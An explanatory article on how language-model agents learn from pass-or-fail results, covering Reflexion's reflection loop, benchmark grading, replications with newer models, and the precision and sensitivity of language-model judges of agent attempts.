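# Language-model judges, self-reflection and memory in agents that learn from pass-or-fail results

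## Background: agents that learn only whether they passed or failed

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in an environment over many steps, repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent uses the feedback it receives to adapt how it acts. An attempt, also called a trial or episode, is one run at a task from start to finish. For many tasks, the only feedback on how well the agent did is a success signal at the end of the attempt, pass or fail, which doesn't identify which step mattered.

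One way to learn from pass-or-fail results leaves the model's weights, the numerical parameters set by training, unchanged. A language model reads the trajectory, the full record of the attempt's observations, thoughts and actions, and gives a verdict of pass or fail. A model then writes a lesson describing what went wrong and what to do differently. The lesson goes into a memory bank, a lasting store that the agent reads from in later attempts. Four questions about this loop are easy to confuse, but a yes to one does not settle the next: whether the verdict is right, whether the lesson is right, whether the agent uses the lesson, and whether the agent improves.

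### Thirty actions, one bit

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turned a collection of simulated household chores into a text game. The player reads a short description of a room and its furniture, receives a goal such as cleaning a pan and putting it on the countertop, and types commands such as go to, open, take, clean and put. The description doesn't include the pan's location, so the player has to search for it, and opening cabinets and drawers one by one can easily take thirty commands. When a command fails or changes nothing, the game prints "Nothing happens", whatever the reason.

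*Reflexion* (2023), by Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, includes a failed attempt at the pan task. The agent tries to take the pan from a stove burner, but the pan is not there, and nothing happens. It then tries to clean the pan at the sink, as if holding it, and again nothing happens. The attempt ends with a reward of 0.

A fail result applies equally to every action in an attempt, including the sensible ones. Working out which actions caused the failure is the credit assignment problem, which *GraphHCA* (2026) describes as attributing a final outcome "to the individual decisions that produced it". In the pan example, the bad grab at the burner caused the failure, and the pointless washing followed from it. As a rough calculation, suppose exactly one of thirty actions was at fault and each is equally suspect. Identifying it takes log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits of information, but a pass-or-fail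 result carries at most one bit. The result carries less when failure was expected, averaging about 0.29 bits per attempt for an agent that succeeds one time in twenty.

Reinforcement learning, the standard way to train on such signals, copes by using a great many attempts. It adjusts the model's weights so that actions followed by reward become more likely. In its basic form, an algorithm called REINFORCE, every action in attempt *i* receives the same weight:

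wᵢ = Rᵢ − b

Here Rᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and b is a baseline, such as the average result of a group of attempts at the same task. The update raises or lowers the log-probability of each action in proportion to wᵢ. Take eight attempts at the pan task, two of them successful. The baseline is 0.25, so every action in the two successes receives a weight of +0.75 and every action in the six failures a weight of −0.25. As *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) describes, the update therefore reinforces useless actions that happened to occur in a success and suppresses useful ones that occurred in a failure. These errors average out only over many attempts, because useful actions occur more often among the successes. If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang,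 Geng and colleagues, 2025) accordingly lists high variance and sample inefficiency among the drawbacks of REINFORCE.

In an extreme case from 2020, Shridhar and colleagues rewarded an agent only for completing a goal, and it made no meaningful progress. The agent had to compose its commands token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word), and they estimated the chance of stumbling on a valid ten-token command at about 7 in 10⁴⁴. Agents built on pretrained language models can write valid commands from the start, and reinforcement learning now works in ALFWorld, but it still takes many attempts. In *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), training on a simulated web shop ran 128 environments at a time for 160 iterations, or about 20,000 attempts. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that comparable runs took 16 hours on 16 A100 processors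 for a model with 7 billion parameters. The reward in those runs is 10 for success and 0 for failure, minus 0.1 for an invalid action, so it gives the agent only slightly more information than a pass-or-fail result.

Researchers have found ways to use the same results to credit smaller parts of an attempt. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) finds identical states that several attempts passed through and compares what the agent did next in each. This raised performance by more than 12% on ALFWorld and more than 9% on the web shop over a method that scores only whole attempts. Converting sparse outcomes into reliable credit for single actions is still an open problem, which *From Outcomes to Steps* called "a central challenge" in October 2026.

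A language model that reads the trajectory has more information than the pass-or-fail result alone. The record of the pan attempt shows that two consecutive commands had no effect, and the model has already learned that a pan has to be in hand before anyone can wash it. It might therefore find the fault after a single failure, which is the hope behind Reflexion. Shinn and colleagues gave their ALFWorld agent about a dozen tries at each task, whereas methods that update weights use thousands. They concede that the approach has no formal guarantee of success.

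### Acting, judging and reflecting

Shinn and colleagues divide the work among three roles. The actor chooses the actions. The evaluator, or judge, scores the finished trajectory. The reflection model uses the trajectory and the score to write advice for the next attempt. One language model may fill all three roles, with a different prompt for each, in which case the score is a self-grade.

Judging and reflecting are easy to confuse because the same model often does both in quick succession. The judge decides only whether the attempt succeeded, and its one-bit verdict can be checked against the true outcome. Reflection has to explain why the attempt turned out as it did and what the agent should do next time. In the pan example, a correct judge need only report a failure, but a good reflection has to add that the pan was not on that burner and that the agent should look elsewhere. A bad reflection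 might advise washing the pan more thoroughly, even though the verdict behind it was correct. Benchmarks seldom come with an answer key for lessons, so a wrong lesson is much harder to catch than a wrong verdict. Reflection also involves a new form of the credit assignment problem. Shinn and colleagues say this is why useful reflections are hard to generate, since the model has to understand where it went wrong before it can give advice.

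Besides language models, Shinn and colleagues used exact comparison with a reference answer, unit tests (small programs that check another program's output) and hand-written rules as judges. They needed their own judge in ALFWorld because the game signals when a task is complete but not when an agent has failed. Their rule stopped an attempt and triggered reflection if the agent repeated an action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or if it took more than 30 actions. As an alternative, they asked a language model to classify the attempt. The rule takes little computation, but it can mistake a slow attempt for a failed one. An agent that would have finished on its 35th action counts as having failed, although Shridhar and colleagues allowed 50 steps in training.

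### The test environments and what decides success

Most experiments on this kind of learning use a handful of public benchmarks, which differ in where their ground truth comes from and how reliable it is.

**ALFWorld** has six types of chore, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, or finding two objects of the same kind. A common test set has 134 tasks in rooms that do not appear in the training tasks. The game engine stores the room's state as a list of facts (the mug is in the microwave, the microwave is closed), and an attempt succeeds when those facts satisfy the goal, so success does not depend on anyone's judgment.

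**WebArena** is a set of working websites, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service, that researchers run on their own machines. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides 812 tasks for these sites, including some deliberately impossible ones that the agent should report as impossible. For tasks that change something, a program inspects the resulting page or database. For questions, the agent's answer is compared with a reference, and where the wording can vary, a language model (originally GPT-4) decides whether the two mean the same. A later evaluation, *Surfer 2* (2025), used a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges for that decision. Some of WebArena's ground truth therefore comes from a language model's judgment, although comparing a short answer with a reference is a much narrower job than judging a whole trajectory.

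**WebShop** is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written shopping requests. In *WebShop* (2022), Yao, Chen and colleagues score the purchase with a formula:

r = r_type × (matching attributes + matching options + price within limit) / (requested attributes + requested options + 1)

The factor r_type lowers the score when the product is the wrong kind. One request is for sneakers that are waterproof, soft-soled, black and blue, and under 90 dollars. A pair that meets every condition except the colour scores 3/4. Success requires a score of exactly 1, so under a pass-or-fail signal buying this pair gets the same result as buying an unrelated product.

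**HotpotQA** tests question answering. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers write about 113,000 questions, most of which require facts from two Wikipedia articles. To answer one of them, an agent must name the earlier band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the album "Apple" came out. The answer is Malfunkshun. Shinn and colleagues counted an answer as a success only if it matched the reference exactly, so "the band Malfunkshun" would fail.

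**HumanEval and MBPP** consist of short Python programming problems, and unit tests decide success. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote the 164 HumanEval problems by hand, with an average of 7.7 tests each. MBPP has 974 problems from crowd workers, each with three tests, and Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, showed the model those tests in the prompt. The original HumanEval tests let some wrong programs pass. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) reports that a larger set of tests cut measured pass rates by up to 19.3% with one try per problem and by up to 28.9% with a hundred. Some MBPP questions were unclear. After Austin and colleagues rewrote or removed them, performance on 100 problems that appear in both versions rose from 63% to 79%.

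In **BIRD**, the task is to turn a plain-language question into a query in SQL, the usual language for databases. Li, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?*, collected 12,751 pairs of questions and reference queries over 95 databases. Two annotators independently wrote a query for each question, and experts settled the cases where the results differed. An attempt passes if its query returns the same result as the reference, so a query with faulty logic can pass if it happens to return the right rows.

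### False passes, false fails and precision

A verdict can be wrong in two ways. A false pass is a failed attempt that receives a pass, like the faulty programs that passed HumanEval's tests. A false fail is a successful attempt that receives a fail, like the correct band name in slightly different words. The table shows 100 attempts by an agent that actually succeeds 40% of the time, with invented figures for the judge.

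| | Verdict: pass | Verdict: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly succeeded | 36 | 4 (false fails) | 40 |
| Truly failed | 12 (false passes) | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

Sensitivity (s) is the probability that a truly successful attempt receives a pass, here 36/40, or 0.9. Leniency (ℓ) is the probability that a truly failed attempt receives a pass, here 12/60, or 0.2. Both divide by a row total, whereas precision, the share of passed attempts that truly succeeded, divides by a column total, giving 36/48, or 0.75. Anyone who reads only the verdicts would put the agent's success rate at 48%, when it is actually 40%.

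Sensitivity and leniency describe the judge, whereas precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If p is the true success rate, then

precision = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·ℓ)

If the same judge grades harder tasks, on which the agent succeeds only 10% of the time, and s and ℓ stay the same, its precision falls from 75% to 33%. Of 100 attempts, the judge passes 9 of the 10 successes and 18 of the 90 failures. Its overall accuracy, the share of all its verdicts that are correct, falls only from 84% to 81%.

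## The reflection loop: turning a failure into written advice

Reflexion introduced the current way of storing written self-advice between attempts. Shinn and colleagues compare the advice to a gradient, which in ordinary training is the set of numbers showing how to change each weight to reduce the error. The advice similarly tells the agent how to improve, but in words, such as a note to look on the other desk.

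### How the loop runs

Reinforcement learning describes an agent by its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action aᵢ in each situation sᵢ. Shinn and colleagues write the policy as

π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ), with θ = {M_a, mem}

Here M_a is the actor model and mem is the text of the stored reflections. In ordinary training θ would stand for the model's weights. In Reflexion M_a never changes, so the agent can learn only through changes to mem, which the program puts into the actor's prompt. The loop runs as follows:

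1. The actor attempts the task with an empty memory, producing a trajectory τ₀.
2. The evaluator M_e scores the trajectory, r₀ = M_e(τ₀). In most of the experiments the score is simply pass or fail.
3. After a pass, the loop ends. After a fail, the reflection model M_sr reads the trajectory, the score and the existing memory, and writes a reflection, sr₀.
4. The program appends sr₀ to mem and drops the oldest reflection if mem has outgrown its limit, Ω.
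5. The environment returns to its starting state, and the actor tries again with mem in its prompt.

Steps 2 to 5 then repeat for τ₁, τ₂ and so on, until an attempt passes or the agent has no attempts left. The published pseudocode mistakenly repeats the loop while the evaluator has not passed the attempt *or* the number of attempts is below the limit. Under that condition, a successful agent would continue until it had used up its attempts, and an agent that kept failing would never stop. In the accompanying text, the loop ends once the evaluator accepts an attempt, so the "or" should be an "and". The verdict therefore both triggers reflection after a fail and ends the learning after a pass.

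The agent keeps only its reflections from one attempt to the next. During an attempt the actor also reads its trajectory so far, which Shinn and colleagues call short-term memory, but the next attempt starts without it. Reflexion is repeated practice on a single problem, because each reflection is used only for the task that produced it. An agent that has learned where the mug is in one room can't use that lesson in the next task. Carrying lessons between tasks requires a larger and more selective memory.

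The limit Ω was usually one to three reflections, because the models of the time could read only a limited amount of text. The ALFWorld and HotpotQA agents kept three reflections, and the programming agents kept one. With a limit of three, advice from the second attempt is gone by the sixth unless a later reflection repeats it.

Too much repetition is also a problem. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined the ALFWorld logs that Shinn and colleagues released with their code. The agent had written at least one reflection on 50 of the tasks, and on 16 of these, at least half of the later reflections were near-copies of earlier ones. The agent may then have three memory slots filled with the same advice. The 16 tasks took an average of 7.6 attempts to solve, compared with 1.5 for the others, although a hard task could easily cause both the repetition and the extra attempts.

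### The mug and the desk lamp

Shinn and colleagues illustrate the loop with an ALFWorld task, "examine the mug with the desklamp". The agent decides to find the mug first and searches the drawers without success. It then finds both the mug and a desk lamp at desk 1, and picks up the mug. It now only has to switch on the lamp, but it starts searching for another one instead. It tries to go to desk 1, where it already is, and nothing happens. It then walks to desk 2, which has no lamp, but writes that it has found one and twice tries to use it. Nothing happens, and the attempt fails.

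In its reflection, the agent writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It notes that the lamp was on desk 1 and plans to start there. On the next attempt, it goes to desk 1, takes the mug and turns on the lamp, finishing in three commands.

The advice worked even though its diagnosis was wrong. The agent's mistake was to leave a desk that had both objects on it and then imagine a lamp on the other desk. The order of the search did no harm, because it had brought the agent to the desk with both objects. In the second attempt, the agent keeps the supposedly faulty order, again planning to find the mug and then the lamp, and it takes the mug first. Shinn and colleagues nevertheless present the reflection as the agent recognising its error. The second attempt succeeded because the agent had the lamp's location, which it could have copied from the trajectory without knowing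 why it had failed.

*Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026) tested on a larger scale whether advice must match the failure to help, in a controlled experiment with a simulated robot arm. A small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, wrote replacements for 252 failed programs for lifting and stacking cubes. Starting afresh each time, it solved 68.3% of the cases within five retries. It solved 85.3% when a fixed table supplied short instructions that matched the type of failure, such as to grasp an object at its centre. With instructions for a different type of failure on the same task, it solved 86.1%. The difference between matched and mismatched instructions is uncertain by about six points either way, so matching may have some small value, but most of the benefit evidently came from general guidance about the task.

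The researchers wrote the instructions in that experiment, and their advice was sound for the cube tasks. In an earlier round of the study, the model wrote its own critiques of its failures and solved only 56.0%, fewer than with plain retries. General guidance can also be wrong for a particular task. When the robot had to pick up a nut by its rim, the instruction to grasp at the centre cut the recovery rate from 97.5% to 82.5%.

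There is also evidence that a correct diagnosis matters. For *BenchTrace* (2026), Huang, Cheng and colleagues collected 1,821 recorded attempts with notes on where and why each had gone wrong. They asked language models whether an attempt contained a failure, which steps it was in and what caused it, then checked whether an agent with that attempt in its history later avoided the same kind of mistake. For single-step errors, the agent avoided the mistake in 48.5% of cases when the model had answered all three questions correctly, and in 37.3% otherwise. Finding the right steps, taken by itself, was associated with slightly worse avoidance. These results are correlations, and mistakes that are easy to explain may also be easy to avoid.

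The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of reuse. An agent that retries the same task in the same room can succeed by remembering one fact, such as where the lamp is. Many of the later attempts in *BenchTrace* were at different tasks, where the lamp's location would not help but understanding the mistake (the agent walked away from what it needed) still might.

### What Reflexion achieved in 2023

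Shinn and colleagues ran a GPT-3 agent on ALFWorld's 134 test tasks. The agent used ReAct, a prompting method in which the model writes out its thoughts between actions. With reflections, it completed 130 of the tasks over 12 trials. The hand-written rule ended an attempt and triggered reflection when the agent repeated actions or the attempt ran too long.

A figure like 130 out of 134 counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, so even an agent that learns nothing will improve with more tries. If an agent has a probability q of solving a task on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is

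1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

An agent with a 0.2 chance of success on each independent attempt has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts. Reflection should therefore be compared with retrying without reflection. Shinn and colleagues included an agent that did this, with the same rule for giving up and the same resets. It stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials and ended at roughly 75%, about 22 percentage points below the reflecting agent. In most of its remaining failures, the agent acted for the rest of the attempt as if it were holding an object that it had never picked up. Reflection removed nearly all of these cases.

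Reflexion tested two kinds of agent on 100 HotpotQA questions. One searched Wikipedia. The other received the relevant passages along with the question, to test only its reasoning. The Reflexion agents kept trying a question until they had failed it three times in a row.

| Model | Search agent | Search agent with Reflexion | Agent given the passages | Agent given the passages, with Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
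| text-davinci-003 | 30% | 55% | 60% | 77% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 26% | 38% | 57% | 71% |
| gpt-4 | 39% | 51% | 68% | 80% |

These gains of 12 to 25 points could have come from seeing the earlier attempt rather than from reflecting on it. To separate the two, Shinn and colleagues gave one agent its most recent trajectory, and another the trajectory plus a reflection. The reflection added 8 points. This is the paper's most direct evidence that putting a failure into words helps in itself, but the paper gives only the net difference, eight questions out of 100, so we can't tell how easily chance could have produced it. If the reflecting agent got eight questions right that the other got wrong, and the reverse never happened, chance would be an unlikely explanation. If those counts were 14 and 6, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time.

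On 100 shopping requests in WebShop, the reflecting agent did no better than the retrying one, and Shinn and colleagues stopped the experiment after four trials. The reflections were unhelpful. They explain that ALFWorld lists the objects and places an agent can act on, whereas a shopper has to invent a precise search query and, when it fails, think of a very different one. An agent that reflects on a poor query tends to produce a similar one. *Retroformer* (2023), which trained the reflection model by reinforcement learning instead of leaving it fixed, improved by only 4% on WebShop after four retries and reached a similar conclusion about verbal feedback on that task.

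Reflexion also raised scores on several programming benchmarks, where the agent wrote its own tests, but it did not help starchat-beta, a weak open model of the time, which had a 26% success rate on HumanEval with or without it. Shinn and colleagues concluded that useful self-correction emerges only in stronger models. A model presumably needs some minimum ability to explain a failure, but above that minimum, the gains they reported did not rise steadily with model strength. On HotpotQA, text-davinci-003, the oldest of the three models, gained the most, and gpt-4 gained no more than gpt-3.5-turbo.

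### The gold-answer objection

The HotpotQA agents had help that a deployed agent would lack. After every attempt, a program compared their answer with the dataset's reference answer (the "gold answer") and stopped the loop if they matched. The agents had no access to the gold answer, but they retried only when their own answer didn't match it.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that this signal accounts for the reported improvement. Suppose a model answers a fraction *a* of the questions correctly at first. When it revises, it corrects a wrong answer with probability *c* and spoils a right one with probability *d*. If the gold answer protects the right answers from revision, accuracy after one round is

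a + (1 − a)·c

which can never be lower than *a*. Without that protection it is

a + (1 − a)·c − a·d

With a = 0.5 and c = d = 0.2, accuracy rises to 60% in the first case and stays at 50% in the second, even though the model is equally good at revising in both.

Huang and colleagues tested this on the same 100 HotpotQA questions, without a search tool. When they used the gold answer to decide when to stop revising, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 49% to 59% and GPT-3.5's from 26% to 29%. When the models had to decide whether to keep an answer, GPT-4's accuracy stayed at 49% after one round of revision and fell to 43% after two, while GPT-3.5's fell to 25%. They also raise a practical objection that is hard to dispute, which is that anyone who already has the right answers has little reason to ask a model for them.

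In the experiments by Shinn and colleagues, the reflections did contribute something beyond the pass-or-fail signal. Agents without reflection received the same signal and could retry at a sampling temperature of 0.7, which lets answers vary between tries, but they never correctly answered a question they had failed the first time. If knowing when to stop were enough, these agents should have improved too. The loop as a whole still relied on information that is unavailable in practice.

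This reply depends on retries being useless without reflection, and later experiments contradict that. Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *VRL-Bench*, repeated the HotpotQA test with GPT-4o-mini, giving each agent up to five attempts. The agent that retried with no memory went from 36% to 50%, correctly answering 14 of the 64 questions it had failed at first. The agent that read its reflections before every retry was one or two points ahead in the middle attempts but ended at 49%, and the final one-point difference is well within the margin of error.

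Luck cannot explain the contrast with 2023. The gpt-4 search agent had failed 61 questions on its first attempt. If each question had a 22% chance of recovery, the rate Bai and colleagues observed, the probability of recovering none would be 0.78⁶¹, less than one in a million. Something about the model or the set-up must have differed, such as how much the model's answers varied between tries. Whatever the cause, a loop that stops when it reaches the gold answer can produce the whole improvement without reflection.

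Potamitis and Arora (2025), in *Are Retrials All You Need?*, compared methods at equal cost instead of an equal number of attempts, using GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B on HotpotQA, HumanEval and an arithmetic puzzle. Asking the model to reason step by step, and asking again after a wrong answer, beat Reflexion within the budget on every benchmark, partly because reflections make each later prompt longer and more expensive. They expect Reflexion to overtake plain retries on HumanEval with a larger budget. They also acknowledge that on HotpotQA their method, like Reflexion, needs the hidden answer to know when to stop.

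The objection applies only to tasks of this kind. In ALFWorld, every agent that plays the game receives a success signal, so a loop that stops on that signal uses only information available in normal play. A real household robot or web agent may not receive such a signal, in which case a judge has to decide whether it succeeded.

### Replications with newer models

Bai and colleagues also reran ALFWorld with GPT-4o-mini, allowing up to six attempts. The agent that retried without memory solved 74.6% of the 134 tasks, almost exactly where the retrying agent had levelled off in 2023. The reflecting agent reached only 76.1% by the third attempt and then stopped improving, so the large advantage that Shinn and colleagues had reported did not reappear.

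Although the totals were similar, reflection solved 15 tasks that plain retrying missed, and plain retrying solved 13 that reflection missed. Bai and colleagues suggest that a reflection can commit the agent to one explanation of its failure, even a wrong one, while an agent with no memory may find another approach by chance. When they hid the reflections from the agent for a random quarter of its retries, it solved 81.3% of the tasks. This was the best result of the five schedules they tried, but the margin over always showing the reflections is small enough to be chance.

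Their logs suggest that reflections help in one modest way, by making the agent less likely to repeat itself. In 304 later ALFWorld attempts, an agent that repeated exactly the same sequence of actions never succeeded. The agent repeated its actions about 38% of the time without its reflections in view, and about 11% of the time with them. Even a mistaken reflection can break the repetition. However, about four in five of the changed attempts also failed.

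Bai and colleagues ran their main comparison with three newer models on WebShop and on MiniWoB, a collection of small tasks on simple web pages. Every agent had up to six attempts at each task, and the first attempt was the same for both methods.

| Benchmark | Model | Retry without memory | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% |
| MiniWoB | GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% |
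| MiniWoB | GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% |
| WebShop | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.0% | 51.0% |
| WebShop | GPT-5.4 nano | 39.0% | 55.0% |
| WebShop | GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50.0% | 46.0% |

The 16-point gain for GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop is too large to be due to chance (95% interval: 8 to 25 points), so the original failure on that benchmark was not a permanent limit of the method. But the same procedure lowered another model's score on the same 100 requests. A developer could not have predicted from the 2023 results, or from the benchmark alone, whether the procedure would raise or lower a model's score.

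There is less support for writing a lesson instead of keeping the record of the failure. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) retried 181 failed attempts by gpt-5.4-mini to fix real bugs in Python projects. A plain retry fixed 29.8% of them. Every form of memory they tried did 5.5 to 9.9 points better, but none of the gains was statistically significant. An agent that read a lesson did 1.7 points worse than one that read a shortened transcript of the same failure, with an interval from 8.7 points worse to 4.9 better. The larger gpt-5.4 also did slightly worse with the lesson, and writing one requires an extra call to the model.

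That interval excludes the 8-point advantage from 2023, but the two experiments tested slightly different things. Shinn and colleagues added a reflection to the trajectory, whereas Ye and colleagues replaced the transcript with one. A summary can only lose information from the record it summarises. It helps if the reader would otherwise miss the important part, and newer models may be better at finding that part themselves. A result from engineering simulation fits this explanation. In *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026), a modern coding agent solved 106 of 110 tasks whether or not the prompt told it to reflect on its files before running the solver. The prompt called for reflection before the run rather than after a failure, so this result tests the model's habit of checking its work more than it tests Reflexion.

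Reflection shows a clearer benefit when the feedback includes more than pass or fail. *DecompGym* (2026) tests agents on designing algorithms that break large optimisation problems into smaller ones. Of 119 cases that failed on the first attempt, a single retry with reflection solved 94, compared with 67 for a fresh start. Much of the advantage came from attempts that an audit had rejected for a stated reason, usually that the agent claimed its solution was optimal without proving it. After such a rejection, the reflecting agent passed the audit on its next try in 42 of 44 cases, while the agent that started afresh without the audit's comments passed in 40 of 101. Given ten attempts, fresh starts nearly caught up, solving 963 of 972 cases compared with 970 for reflection. GPT-6 Luna failed mostly because its solutions fell short of a target value, and the feedback reported only the shortfall.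 Within three attempts, it solved 75 of 81 problems with reflection and 76 without.

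## Language-model judges of agent attempts and how often they are right

Someone who asks an agent to cancel an order or tidy a spreadsheet usually has no program that can check the result. A language model can judge the agent's trajectory far more cheaply than a person can, but its mistakes carry over into the agent's reflections.

### What a judge sees and what it decides

*Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents two designs for judges of web and phone agents. In the end-to-end design, GPT-4V, a model that accepts images, receives the user's instruction, the agent's list of actions and a screenshot, then writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. In the caption-then-reason design, one model describes the screenshot in words, and a text-only model reasons from the description. This second design works with models that anyone can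 download, and a developer can read the caption to check how the screen was described to the judge. However, any detail missing from the caption is unavailable to the reasoning model. Pan and colleagues also hid the instruction from the captioning model, because with the instruction it tended to describe things that would have suited the task but were not on the page.

Their judges usually saw only the last screen. Earlier screens did not help in preliminary tests, probably because the models of the time handled long inputs poorly. Newer models make better use of them. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, gave a simple judge either the final screenshot of a phone task or 48 screenshots spread over the attempt. The 48 screenshots raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 points, depending on the model. A likely reason is that an agent that sends a message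 and returns to the home screen leaves no sign of success in the final screenshot. The screenshots have to stay legible, though. For the same total number of pixels, accuracy was three to four points lower with 192 tiny screenshots than with 48 larger ones.

A web judge can also read the page as text, usually as an accessibility tree, the structured list of page elements that screen readers use. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, compared screenshots with page text using GPT-4o mini as the judge. Screenshots gave higher precision (64.5%, against 61.5% for text), while text gave higher sensitivity (86.1%, against 78.3%). Supplying both gave results in between. With neither, the judge had only the agent's actions and stated reasoning, yet its precision fell only to 60.7%, so it apparently relied heavily on the agent's own account. A judge without the text can also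 miss real successes. *RMSWeb* (2026) re-examined attempts that a screenshot-based judge had failed. In about 42% of the attempts wrongly marked as failures, the facts supporting the agent's answer appeared only in the page text.

Some judges give one verdict for the whole attempt, and others score each step. The step-by-step version by Pan and colleagues queries the model once per action, and the model labels that action as completing the task, making progress or contributing nothing. Human annotators agreed with 43 of 50 sampled labels.

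*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) divides the work by criterion instead. Its Universal Verifier writes a list of criteria from the instruction alone, picks the screenshots most relevant to each criterion, and scores the attempt against the criteria. It writes the list before seeing the attempt because a model that writes criteria and scores the attempt at the same time tends to tailor the criteria to what the agent did. The verifier also scores conduct and outcome separately. An agent that finds the right product and then hits a login wall gets full marks for conduct, but the attempt still fails.

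### Early agreement figures

On WebArena, the judges built by Pan and colleagues agreed with the benchmark's checks on 74.4% to 82.1% of attempts. On 120 Android tasks, they agreed with human verdicts 89.8% to 92.9% of the time. These ranges exclude a small open model that judged screenshots directly and agreed only 68% of the time on WebArena and 70% on Android.

The WebArena figures are weaker than they look. The agent succeeded on only about 15% of the tasks, so a judge that failed every attempt unread would have agreed with the reference about 85% of the time, more often than any of the real judges. In terms of sensitivity and leniency, agreement is

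accuracy = p·s + (1 − p)·(1 − ℓ)

When successes are rare, the first term is small, and accuracy mostly measures how many failures the judge catches. A judge that marks every attempt as a failure catches them all, but its verdicts give the agent no information.

Pan and colleagues also examined 30 wrong WebArena verdicts from each judge. Misread or badly described screens accounted for at most a tenth of the errors. For the judges based on GPT-4 and GPT-4V, about half of the errors came from faulty reasoning and about 30% from unclear tasks or success criteria. The judge's reasoning was also wrong in about a tenth of the correct verdicts.

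### Expert labels and faulty rules

*AgentRewardBench* tested judges against the labels of human experts rather than automatic checks. Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 attempts by four agents on five web benchmarks, including WebArena. Six experts labelled the attempts, and the researchers compared the verdicts of 12 judges with those labels. The table shows some of the results, including those for the benchmarks' own rule-based checks.

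| Grader | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, page text | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Caption-then-reason design, GPT-4o | 67.7% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, page text | 64.3% | 89.8% |

Every judge had a precision of 70% or less, so the experts had failed at least 30% of the attempts that each judge passed. The share of failed attempts that a judge passed can be much lower. The experts passed roughly a quarter of attempts on the three largest benchmarks, and at that success rate the GPT-4o judge's figures imply that it passed only about 12% of the attempts that the experts had failed.

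The rules' passes were more trustworthy than the judges', but the rules missed 44% of the real successes. One WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule accepted only the park's name, so an agent that replied with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park failed. Pan and colleagues used the same set of rules as their reference on WebArena, so some of the verdicts they counted as false passes were probably correct.

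Errors like these can change which agent looks better. On WebArena, experts gave the GPT-4o agent a success rate of 42.3% and the Qwen2.5-VL agent 33.3%. Rule-based grading put the rates at 25.6% and 29.5%, and the GPT-4o judge put them at 50.0% and 52.6%. Both automatic methods wrongly ranked the Qwen2.5-VL agent higher, although the rules underestimated both agents' success rates and the judge overestimated them.

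Coded checks still miss some successes. *Back to Basics* (2026) compared them with a language-model judge that had access to a human recording of each task, and a person reviewed a sample of attempts where the two disagreed. In that sample, the grader that failed the attempt was usually wrong. The person upheld 34 of the 36 passes given only by the judge and 19 of the 24 given only by the coded checks.

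Human labels are also open to dispute. Two annotators in *AgentRewardBench* who labelled the same attempts agreed on success 89.3% of the time. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 attempts that the benchmark's experts had passed and rejected eight under their own definition of success. When they showed their own annotators the Universal Verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from pass to fail. The researchers attribute the changes to failures that the annotators had overlooked, but some annotators may also have abandoned correct verdicts because the explanation was fluent.

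An agent sometimes fails a task that nobody could have completed, because the task was infeasible or the environment was broken. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) sorts recorded fails into real failures, checker errors, broken tasks and unclear cases. This sorting is hard to automate. Two language models working independently disagreed on the verdict or the category for 74 of 150 attempts.

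### How the agent's success rate changes a judge's precision

The formula for precision from the background section is easier to interpret when rewritten as odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = [p / (1 − p)] × (s / ℓ)

The odds of success before the verdict are p / (1 − p). A pass multiplies them by s/ℓ, which is 4.5 for the illustrative judge with s = 0.9 and ℓ = 0.2. If half of all attempts succeed, even odds become 4.5 to 1, a precision of 82%. If a tenth succeed, odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 2, which is the 33% precision found earlier. A published precision figure therefore can't be applied to another agent or set of tasks without adjustment.

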